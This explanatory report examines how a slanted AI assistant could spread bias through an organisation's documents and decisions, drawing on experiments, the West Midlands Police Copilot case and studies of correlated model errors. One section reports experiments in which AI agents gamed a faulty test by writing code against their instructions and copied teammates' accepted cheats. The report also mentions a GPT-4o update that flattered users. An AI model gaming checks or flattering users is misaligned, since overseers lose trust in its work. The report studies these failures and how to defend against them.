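The store now holds two documents that agree and were written by different people. Even if the vendor has since fixed the fault, an accurate model will still give a slanted answer if it relies on slanted sources. An analyst who checks the citation will find a colleague's review that supports the answer.

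Whether the error keeps spreading depends on how many new slanted documents each existing one leads to before somebody deletes it or it goes out of date. Call that number R. If R stays constant and below 1, one faulty review leads to this many slanted documents on average, including itself:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The expected total is two documents when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. It has no limit when R is 1 or above. R would be low in a department where analysts usually open the delivery records, and higher in one where they base each memo on the previous one.

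This loop is an inference, and its fourth step is the weakest because some retrieval software may prefer original records to reviews. The goblins are a measured example of a similar loop, since OpenAI found many of them in the model-written text it had used for training. The foundry loop would run through a document store instead of training. Reusing drafts can also do good. If a careful analyst adds the lawsuit to the review, everyone who later asks about the foundry may hear about it.

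### Cheating that spreads between agents

Experiments with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, offer some evidence that a fault can spread through shared work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for checking its code contained a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail that test. An agent could accept the failure, report the faulty test, or violate its instructions by writing code that produced the wrong answer.

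In one experiment, the agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat didn't fully stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated.

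Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, put one cheating agent in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In networks where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. In networks where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% after those rounds.

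The results varied by model. Most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Office research is very different from these experiments. Cheating was the only way to pass the test, whereas an assistant gains nothing by leaving out the foundry's lawsuit. The agents broke an explicit rule, but a slanted summary may not break any. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In an office, a person usually reads a draft before it goes into the store, and may correct it.

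The experiment closest to the document loop found little effect. An agent that had seen an accepted cheat wrote notes, and a new agent then worked on a different problem with only those notes. The new agent cheated 39% of the time, compared with 32% when the first agent hadn't seen a cheat. But the notes were about another problem, while a review of the foundry would be about the same supplier the next analyst was researching.

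In another experiment, Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance of the cheat, which cut copying from 96% to 68%. If the assistant treated documents the same way, attaching a correction to the flattering review might not be enough, and the manufacturer would do better to delete the review. Vaid did not test whether removing a cheat from the record stops it from spreading.

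## Do small changes in an assistant's output change what people think and decide?

A slanted answer about the foundry does harm only if it persuades the analysts who read it. Researchers have tested this by giving people an AI system with a planted bias, then comparing their opinions or choices with those of people who worked without the system. People generally move toward the planted bias, often without realizing it. Evidence from real organizations is much scarcer.

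### Writing with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For half of these people, the researchers had told the model to explain why social media is good, and for the other half, why it is bad. The instructions were a sentence or two long and hidden from the writers, much like a line in a company's system prompt.

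People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side in their posts as people who wrote alone. Convenience explains some of this difference, because accepting a suggestion saves typing, and the fastest writers followed the assistant most. But people's opinions also changed. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favorable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. The critical assistant shifted opinion by 0.19 standard deviations.

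If the manufacturer's forty analysts changed their minds at the same rate, four more of them would call the foundry sound. Chance alone could easily change the number by three, so a manager who asked around the office would have no reason to suspect the assistant.

Only 10% of the writers who agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, recognized that its suggestions were unbalanced, even though 86% of the full sentences it suggested took the side it was set up to favor. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the slant strong to find out what was possible. A milder slant would probably persuade fewer people, but it would also be harder to notice.

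Several of the same researchers ran two follow-up experiments with 2,582 people in total, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). They preregistered both, recording their plans in advance. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 that favored testing. Others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without its help.

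People who used the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone, or about an eighth of the scale's range. Reading the list of arguments had a weaker effect. An analyst who only reads a summary of the foundry's record is much like the people who read the list, so the half-point figure may overstate the effect on that analyst. It is more relevant to an analyst who also writes the contract memo with the assistant's help.

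Roughly 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions also shifted. They chose to ignore the suggestions, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. In the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing probably started further from the assistant's position than average, which would make their shift more striking.

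In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a biased assistant moved from their earlier position toward the assistant's, while those who wrote alone didn't move.

### Warnings

In the second experiment, the researchers also warned some people about the assistant's bias before they started writing and told others immediately afterward. Neither message reduced the shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who received AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

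Warnings may work better when people know that an AI is trying to change their minds. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) studied conversations in which a chatbot challenged people's opinions on political and economic issues. A strong message about the chatbot's bias lowered people's ratings of its persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations, but their general trust in AI by only 0.10. Someone finishing a sentence about fracking may not feel that anybody is arguing with them, and so may not know what to resist. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments also differ in other ways.

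It's also unclear why writing with a biased assistant changes opinions. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their views to fit what they have written, infer their views from it, or have the assistant's arguments fresh in mind. The experiments didn't measure whether the shift lasts for weeks.

### Learning a system's mistakes

Other experiments have used tasks that, unlike opinions about fracking, have correct answers. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture was a grid of dark and light cells. For half of the participants, more dark cells than light meant that the patient was ill, and for the other half the rule was reversed. A pretend AI labeled each picture "positive" or "negative". It labeled five in six pictures correctly, but always mislabeled those with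 40% dark cells and 60% light.

In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who worked without the AI misjudged an average of only 0.7 of the ten misleading pictures, while those who saw its labels misjudged 2.2.

In the second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, Vicente and Matute took the AI away partway through. While people had the AI, they misjudged 35% of the misleading pictures, compared with 6% for people who always worked alone. After it was gone, they still misjudged 18%, compared with 5%. They also applied its mistake to five pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the rule gave no answer. On average, they classified 2.9 of these in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 2.2 for the people who had worked alone.

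So a slant may persist in analysts' saved documents and habits after the fault that caused it is fixed. Vicente and Matute tested the effect on habits only within a single session. But even a brief aftereffect would matter if an analyst signed a two-year contract while it lasted.

The pretend AI gave only one-word labels, but fluent explanations can have a similar effect. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), people chose personality traits for men and women with the help of AI recommendations. Recommendations that followed gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, and those that defied the stereotypes reversed the pattern. The results were much the same when GPT-3.5 explained the recommendations in ordinary language.

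In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) found that a learned bias can grow with use. They showed people sets of twelve faces and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad than happy, but an AI called 65% of them sad. On each of 300 trials, people gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. They changed their answer in 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, compared with 11% when their partner was human.

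The participants' first answers also drifted toward "sad", even though they gave these before seeing the AI's answer for that set. They called 51% of the sets sad in the first block of trials with the AI and 61% in the last. People with a human partner did not drift in this way. One reason is that the human partners were less biased than the AI. But participants also learned less of the AI's bias when Glickman and Sharot presented the AI as a human, so people's beliefs about AI mattered too.

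Glickman and Sharot trained the AI in this experiment on the answers of an earlier group of people, who had called 53% of the sets sad, and it amplified their slight bias. A vendor that trains a model on users' judgments could get a similar result, although this AI was a small image classifier, not a language model.

In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. One algorithm overestimated the figure by 25 points on average. After people had used it for 30 trials, their own estimates were about 2 points higher than before. A second algorithm made equally large errors at random and caused no detectable bias. In a follow-up, 50 people used only the biased algorithm for five blocks of trials. Their bias averaged 5 points and was still growing. People absorbed between 8% and 20% of the algorithm's bias, far less than the half weight assumed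 in the thousand-analyst example. But they made these estimates before seeing the algorithm's answer, whereas an analyst usually reads the assistant's answer before deciding.

Accurate advice influenced people about as much as biased advice did, but people thought the accurate algorithm had affected them more. Those who used an accurate algorithm reduced their own typical error from 15.0 points to 13.5.

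### Whether it helps to judge first

An analyst could try to stay independent by forming an opinion of the foundry before asking the assistant. Vicente and Matute expected this to help. In their third experiment, 197 people made half of their diagnoses with the AI and half without it, with some using the AI first and others using it second. The table shows how many of the misleading pictures participants misjudged.

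| Order | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had just done the task well on their own made as many errors after they were given the AI's advice as people who had used the AI from the start. About 81% of all participants noticed mistakes in the advice.

People can also answer each question themselves before seeing the AI's answer, which is different from practicing alone. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) tested this on trainee teachers, who had to choose a teaching plan for a classroom scenario. One group recorded a plan, a reason and a confidence rating before seeing the AI's recommendation. Another group saw the recommendation first and then had a chance to reconsider. The trainees who recorded their own plan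 first were less susceptible to bad advice.

However, the people who judged faces in Glickman and Sharot's study also answered first every time, and their judgments still drifted. Answering first may protect that answer but not later ones, because the person then sees the AI's response and learns from it. An analyst who reviews one foundry a year is in a similar position to the trainee teachers, while one who reviews suppliers every day for months is more like the people who saw the AI's answer to 300 sets of faces.

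### Leaving things out

The assistant in the foundry example says nothing false but misleads by what it emphasizes and omits. None of these experiments tested that kind of summary. The closest evidence comes from studies of search results and pictures, where the bias was in what people saw most of.

*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all* (2024) gave people search results that favored one side of a question. In one experiment, the question was whether people are born gay or choose to be. Before searching, 135 people in the two biased groups chose the side that their results would favor. Afterward 159 did, an increase of 17.8%. On a separate rating scale, both groups moved about one point toward the favored view, while a control group moved by less than 0.2 points. People using a search engine can scroll down and open a page that disagrees, but an assistant's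 summary may contain no trace of what the assistant left out.

Glickman and Sharot tested pictures from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When they asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men, a larger share than in the real profession. Participants were asked to pick the most likely financial manager from six faces. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% of the time after seeing them for a second and a half each. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead barely changed its choices. No single picture was misleading, since many financial managers are white men, but together the pictures overstated white men's share of the profession.

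### Professionals

Most of these participants were students or people doing online tasks for a few dollars, and the available studies give little reassurance that professionals are less easily swayed. The best-known trial took place in 2023 with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom worked with GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, those consultants worked faster and produced better work. On a business problem chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without it. GPT-4 is long out of date and a current model might solve that problem easily, so the result is now mainly evidence that professionals can accept a plausible wrong answer in their own field.

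Vicente and Matute describe two earlier studies of medical decisions. In one, biased recommendations strongly influenced how both experts and non-experts responded to mental health emergencies, while people who received no recommendations showed no bias. In the other, clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when an AI gave them incorrect advice. Neither study involved a chat assistant, and both tested individuals rather than a department whose members could consult each other.

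### Forecasters on Metaculus

Theodor Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for AI influence on a real group, the people who forecast on Metaculus. The website collects their estimates of the probability of future events and combines them into a community forecast. Spiro asked whether different AI models make the same errors, and whether the community had started to make those errors too.

Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 Metaculus questions whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors of the three pairs of models correlated at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, an average of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise", and that consulting all three is worth about 1.3 independent forecasts. The formula for equivalent independent judges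 gives 1.2.

But this method overstates how strongly the models' mistakes are correlated, because every model's error on a question is measured against the same outcome. Suppose two perfect forecasters both give a 70% chance to events that happen 70% of the time. Their errors are identical on every question, so the correlation is 1, even though neither has made a mistake.

Even forecasters who know nothing and have nothing in common can have highly correlated errors. If their forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the outcome, and vary equally, then:

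correlation of errors = variance of outcomes / (variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts)

For events that happen 30% of the time, the variance of the outcomes is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If each person's forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, their variance is 0.04. The errors then correlate at 0.21/(0.21 + 0.04) = 0.84, which is higher than the 0.77 Spiro found. The real models' forecasts were somewhat informative about the outcomes, so this calculation doesn't show how much of the 0.77 is an artifact. It does mean that the 0.77 can't be taken at face value, or compared directly with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for human forecasters.

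The same data contain better evidence that the models shared a bias. All three overestimated the probability that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The models had to answer from a title and some background, without looking anything up, so office assistants with different sources might agree less.

For the second question, Spiro took 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and compared the last community forecast before November 1 with the first after February 1, 2023. Forecasts moved toward what the models would predict (a correlation of 0.20), but they also moved toward the truth, as forecasts should when more information comes in.

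After adjusting for the community's tendency to move toward the truth anyway, Spiro detected no influence from the models. For every 10 points that separated the community from the models, the community moved an estimated 0.23 points toward them (95% confidence interval −0.27 to 0.73). If the real influence were as large as this estimate, a study of this size would have only a 23% chance of detecting it. Spiro estimates that a proper test would need about 500 questions.

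An even bigger problem is that the second forecast could come as little as two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people had made a habit of consulting it and the three models that Spiro tested did not yet exist. We can therefore infer very little from the result about people who have used an assistant for years. Metaculus forecasters also had good reason to ignore AI, because their average squared error was 0.084, about half the best model's 0.161.

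Spiro also compared errors by subject. Before ChatGPT, the community's biases across five subjects closely resembled the models' (a correlation of 0.87). Afterward the correlation was −0.28. For example, the forecasters had overestimated the chance of technology events about as much as the models did, and then stopped. Spiro suggests that people who understood technology may have learned to correct for AI's overconfidence. But the later period had only eight technology questions, and a change this large across five subjects could easily have happened by chance.

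Spiro proposed, based on the earlier resemblance, that models learn their biases from people. If so, an assistant may do more to confirm its users' mistakes than to introduce new ones. For example, purchasing analysts who were already too lenient with established suppliers would find the same leniency in the assistant's answers and might mistake it for independent support.

### Code on Kaggle

Programming contests on the site Kaggle provide evidence about what people produce after years of AI use. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, so researchers can check whether solutions are becoming more alike. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined 61,565 public submissions to 285 of these contests between 2019 and mid-2026.

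The clearest change was in the "random seed", a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Almost any number will do, but programmers have long favored 42. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 92% by May 2026.

Burtch then excluded the seeds and measured how similar the programs were in their literal text and, using an AI model, in what they were meant to do. The text became more alike after ChatGPT's release, especially in routine details such as variable names and data-loading commands. Burtch found no significant convergence in approach, and contestants' use of machine-learning algorithms didn't become more uniform. The pattern was the same among people who had competed before ChatGPT existed, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain it.

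The finding on approach is less certain than the one on text. Burtch also estimated each contest's reliance on AI from code comments that seemed machine-written. Contests with more of these comments had somewhat more similar approaches, but this association was about half as strong as the one for text.

Burtch's explanation is that people keep control of some choices and leave others to the assistant. A contestant may ask for a particular algorithm but not mention the seed, so contestants' algorithms stay varied while their seeds converge on the assistant's choice. This is a problem for the purchasing analysts, because someone who asks "Is this foundry reliable?" has left the assistant to decide which facts matter, the most important part of the judgment.

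Kaggle also rewards people for finding solutions others have missed. Burtch expects more convergence in routine work, where nobody gains from being original. Supplier research is probably closer to routine work.

### A Copilot error in a police assessment

In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police prepared a report on an Aston Villa football match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group was considering whether to keep Maccabi's fans away. Sky Sports' *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence* reports that the police mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Maccabi's fans were not allowed to attend the Villa game on November 6.

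The chief constable, Craig Guildford, and an assistant chief constable told Parliament's Home Affairs Committee that the mistake came from a Google search. Guildford also said the force hadn't used AI to prepare its intelligence reports. After appearing twice, he wrote to apologize and explained that the imaginary match had come from Microsoft Copilot.

The official account includes HMICFRS's *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter that the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), sent to the home secretary on January 14. HMICFRS, which inspects police forces, had reviewed recordings and documents from four police command meetings and two safety group meetings. Cooke found that the police had overstated the threat from Maccabi's fans and understated the danger to them, according to the parliamentary statement in Westminster Brief's *West Midlands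 Police*. One of Guildford's officers blamed incorrect evidence on "an AI hallucination", meaning false information that the model had generated.

The Home Affairs Committee published *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) on February 22. LBC, a British radio station, reports that the committee accused the force of "confirmation bias" and of failing to do "even basic due diligence". Harris (2026) adds in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* that the controversy had already forced Guildford out. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (2026), which investigates complaints against the police, wrote to the committee in August about its investigation of Guildford and other members of the force.

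The case shows that an assistant's error can get into an official assessment, get past senior staff and reach an outside body that relies on the assessment. Even the people in charge gave the wrong explanation of where the error had come from. But the known error came from a single query, so the case doesn't show one slant affecting many employees' judgments. It's also hard to say how much Copilot affected the outcome. If the committee was right about confirmation bias, the force was already inclined to believe that the fans were dangerous, and might have reached the same conclusion without the West Ham match.

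The error came to light under intense political scrutiny, and anyone could check whether the match had happened. An exaggerated description of a real match would have been much harder to catch.

### From paid volunteers to a purchasing department

A purchasing analyst has more reason to be careful than the people in these experiments. Jakesch and colleagues paid their participants $1.50 for about six minutes' work, and nobody lost anything by being wrong. Care probably helps, though analysts can be in a hurry too. The assistant's influence on what people wrote was about half as large among those who spent four to six minutes writing as among those who took less than 160 seconds. But it didn't disappear, and the slower writers may have differed in other ways.

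Knowing a supplier should also help an analyst resist the assistant's influence. An analyst who has dealt with the foundry for ten years already knows about the late shipments, while one looking up a new supplier may have no opinion for the assistant to overcome. Jakesch and colleagues chose a subject on which few people had firm views, so their results apply better to the new supplier. However, Williams-Ceci and colleagues shifted opinions on the death penalty, on which many people presumably already had firm views.

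Months of use could make the influence stronger or weaker. The learned bias grew during the experiments, which suggests that longer exposure would make it worse. But real work eventually provides feedback. If the foundry keeps missing deliveries, the analysts will learn that the assistant's output was too favorable to it, though perhaps only after they have renewed the contract. Glickman and Sharot say more research is needed on how long the bias lasts.

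Colleagues could also weaken or strengthen the effect. The experiments mostly tested people one at a time, so most participants had no coworker who might mention, for example, a lawsuit that the summary left out. But a coworker who has read the same slanted summary may simply agree.

A small shift in opinion changes a decision only if the decision was already close, so it matters most for borderline suppliers and when many analysts make such decisions at once.

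None of these studies measured a shift in the beliefs of a whole organization. The study of Metaculus comes closest, but its forecasters are a loose community who didn't share an assistant. A direct test would give a slanted assistant to a random half of a company's employees and an unslanted one to the rest, on a subject where the slant could do no harm. It would need nearly 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size that Jakesch and colleagues found. With only the forty analysts, the smallest shift it could reliably detect would be about 0.9 standard deviations.

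## Which technical designs limit the damage?

In the writing experiments, warning people about an assistant's bias didn't protect them from it, so an employer would do better to catch biased answers before the forty analysts read them. The employer can compare one model's answers with another's, control changes to the assistant, track the documents it draws on, and test its answers regularly. Most of the evidence for these designs comes from laboratory measurements and from incidents the designs might have prevented.

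### Two models in one product

Microsoft has built cross-checking between models into Researcher, the part of Copilot that writes long reports from the web and an employee's work files.

In one option, Critique, OpenAI's GPT writes the report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it, according to Microsoft's instructions. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026), a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, explains that the reviewing model looks for unreliable sources, gaps in coverage and claims without a proper citation, then produces an improved report. The other option, Model Council, gives GPT and Claude the same question at the same time. Each writes a full report, and a judge model summarizes where they agree and differ. An analyst can read both reports rather than rely on the summary.

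Microsoft tested Critique on 100 research tasks against Researcher running on a single model. Breadth and depth of analysis improved most, by 3.33 points, and factual accuracy rose by 2.58 points. For scale, the best rival system scored about 50 overall. There was no clear gain on "needle-in-a-haystack" tasks, which require finding an obscure fact, such as a lawsuit that appears in one court filing. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, graded the answers using a marking guide for each task, but it may still have missed errors that the model that wrote the drafts also tends to make.

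Microsoft says citations improved mainly through better use of existing sources, not wider coverage. So Claude might move the foundry's lawsuit from the last paragraph to the first, but it probably wouldn't find a lawsuit that GPT's search had missed. Claude also starts from GPT's draft. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns of "conformity bias", in which AI agents reinforce one another's errors instead of evaluating them independently. Council is better protected because its models write separately, and the summary should list a lawsuit that only one of them mentions as a difference. But Critique is the default, so an analyst has to choose Council.

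Both options began in an early-access program that an employer must join. The employer's administrator must also allow Anthropic's models. In August, Microsoft (2026) still listed Critique as in development, with general release planned for December.

### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

A second model helps most when its errors are independent of the first one's. Software engineers once assumed this kind of independence in "N-version programming", in which several people write the same program separately and the system takes the majority answer. If two programs each fail once in a thousand runs, and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in a million runs.

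Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

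Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Different programmers had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so choosing programmers from different places hadn't helped much.

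Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. If AI vendors run similar tests, the faults that survive may be the ones they all tend to miss.

The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work. The original paper concluded that the method may be less reliable than it would be if programs failed independently, but that it can still be useful. The published counts support this. A single program failed on about 700 tests in a million on average, and a random pair failed together on about 13, compared with about 0.4 if failures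 were independent. A second program would still have exposed about 98% of the first one's failures.

### How often language models err together

Language models share errors much more often than those programs did. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On a set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 of them, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set, which mostly had ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

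Changing vendors made little difference. On the first set, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so a company that buys the two best models may find that both fail on the same questions.

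When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty in data from the same two sources, some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of agreement look like independence, so the statistics alone can't show how much of the agreement is excessive. As Knight and Leveson point out, it makes no practical difference why programs fail together. If both models miss the lawsuit because the filing is hard to interpret, the analysts still won't hear about it. The reason matters to an employer mainly when choosing a remedy, because if the question is hard, the employer needs better documents or an expert rather than a third model.

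The three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones by the formula for equivalent independent judges, though the correlation behind that figure (0.77) is probably too high. Results from other studies range from nearly independent errors to nearly identical ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), Josef Chen gave 15 larger models a mix of mathematics, science and general questions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks. The table gives the average correlation between two models' errors, but the rows are only roughly comparable because the studies measured errors differently.

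| Models and task | Correlation | Two answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| The same small model asked twice, rough estimates | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, forecasts | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Different small models, rough estimates | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| Larger models from different vendors, mixed questions | 0.46 | 1.37 |
| Claude and Gemini, 62 tasks | 0.12 | 1.79 |

Claude and Gemini had nearly independent errors on the 62 tasks, but versions of the same two models correlated at 0.74 on forecasts. An employer therefore can't rely on a published correlation for a pair of vendors and would have to measure how much the models' errors overlap on its own kind of question.

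Adding more models soon stops helping. Thirty answers from different small models were worth only 1.65 independent ones. Josef Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%), more than twice the share that correlations between pairs of models would predict. No vote or selection among the models' answers can be right on a problem they all fail. Some of the 17 may reflect errors in the answer key or the automatic marking, since the 67 included some of the strongest models then available.

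Some evidence also favors mixing models. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of queries among models when making a forecast, and the best mix always included more than one model. With five queries, it included four models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because its predictions overlapped least with the others'. An employer choosing a second model should therefore consider whether its mistakes differ from the first model's, as well as how well it scores.

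### Disagreement as an alarm

A majority vote is a poor way to use several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, though some of that is luck, because when 15 models choose from a short list, at least one will often pick the right answer. Analysts can still use disagreements between models to decide which answers to check.

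Engineers have used paired programs in this way. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 system that disconnects when its two programs keep giving different outputs, and a Swedish railway system that turns the signals red when its two programs disagree. Neither system determines which program is right. The manufacturer could similarly require somebody to read the original documents when two models disagree about a supplier.

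A rough calculation shows how many errors a second model might catch. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of factual questions and their errors correlate at 0.46. When the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong about 51% of the time. If they then give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as in Kim and colleagues' first set, the models disagree on about 69% of the first model's errors, and the other 31% go undetected. The models would disagree on about 12% of all questions, and the first model would have been right in roughly four in ten of those cases. Checking every disagreement would be a lot of work, but much less than checking every answer.

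Slant is harder to catch this way than a wrong answer. The late shipments might be "minor delays" in one report and "occasional lateness" in the other, and comparing the reports would not reveal the slant. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when similar models all fail, the result looks like corroboration, and advises treating unanimous agreement on an ambiguous question as a possible warning sign. Following this advice literally would produce many false alarms, because models also agree when they are right.

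An assistant that chooses one of several models for each question doesn't let an analyst compare their answers. In one of Josef Chen's tests, a language model received a summary of 15 models' strengths and had to pick the best one to answer each question. It picked the same model every time. Copilot's auto mode also weighs speed and cost, so it may spread questions more widely, but an analyst still gets only one model's answer to each question.

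### Faults a second vendor can catch

Adding a second vendor's model offers little protection against a bias that both models learned in training. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests several reasons why separately built models might converge, including overlapping web text and similar training on human feedback. Cohen and colleagues prove a related result for simpler learning systems. If a small group of qualified people is missing from shared training data, every model trained on those data may reject them, and retraining on the same data won't reliably help. Likewise, if the web contains little about a small foundry beyond its own publicity, several vendors' models may repeat its flattering claims about itself.

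A second vendor's model is much more likely to help when the fault comes from only one vendor. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users didn't affect Claude, nor did Anthropic's serving faults affect ChatGPT. The correlations in the table come from models working normally, so they are little help in estimating how often two vendors release bad updates in the same week.

How much a second model helps also depends on what else it shares with the first. Users reach GenAI.mil's three models, for example, through one portal. The table lists a second model inside the same assistant separately from a second assistant.

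| Fault | Second vendor's model in the same assistant | Separate assistant from a second vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Slant in text that both vendors used for training | Little help | Little help |
| One vendor's bad model update | Helps | Helps |
| Altered company system prompt | No help if both models receive it | Helps if its prompt is separate |
| Forged document in the company's store | Little help | Helps if it uses other sources |
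| Fault in the portal or search software | No help | Helps |

Common business advice can increase how much models have in common. *Do You Own Your Enterprise Cortex?* (Arnoldsen, Lesser and colleagues, 2026), a Boston Consulting Group article, recommends that companies keep their rules and knowledge in one layer of their own and make the models that draw on it easy to replace. This is a sensible way to avoid dependence on a vendor, but a false entry in that layer would reach every model.

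The cheapest useful option for the manufacturer may be to give a few analysts, or whoever approves the contracts, a different vendor's assistant that has no access to the shared store. This assistant would have less information about the foundry's deliveries, and the company would have to pay for extra subscriptions and spend more time. But the assistant could search public records for the lawsuit without first reading a colleague's flattering review.

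### Version pinning

Version pinning keeps an assistant on one fixed model version until the employer has tested a new one. Developers who build on a vendor's model can often request a dated version, as Josef Chen did for most of the models in the smaller pool. A company that buys a ready-made assistant may not have that choice. It could run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep. Arnoldsen and colleagues point out, however, that the company then depends on one version of the model and on the team that runs it.

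A manufacturer that waited two weeks before adopting any update would never have used the flattering version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI withdrew it within days. The wait would also give the company time to run its own tests. But waiting works partly because other customers find the faults first. They wouldn't find a fault that affected only answers about the manufacturer's foundry, and if every company waited, no customers would be using the update to find its faults.

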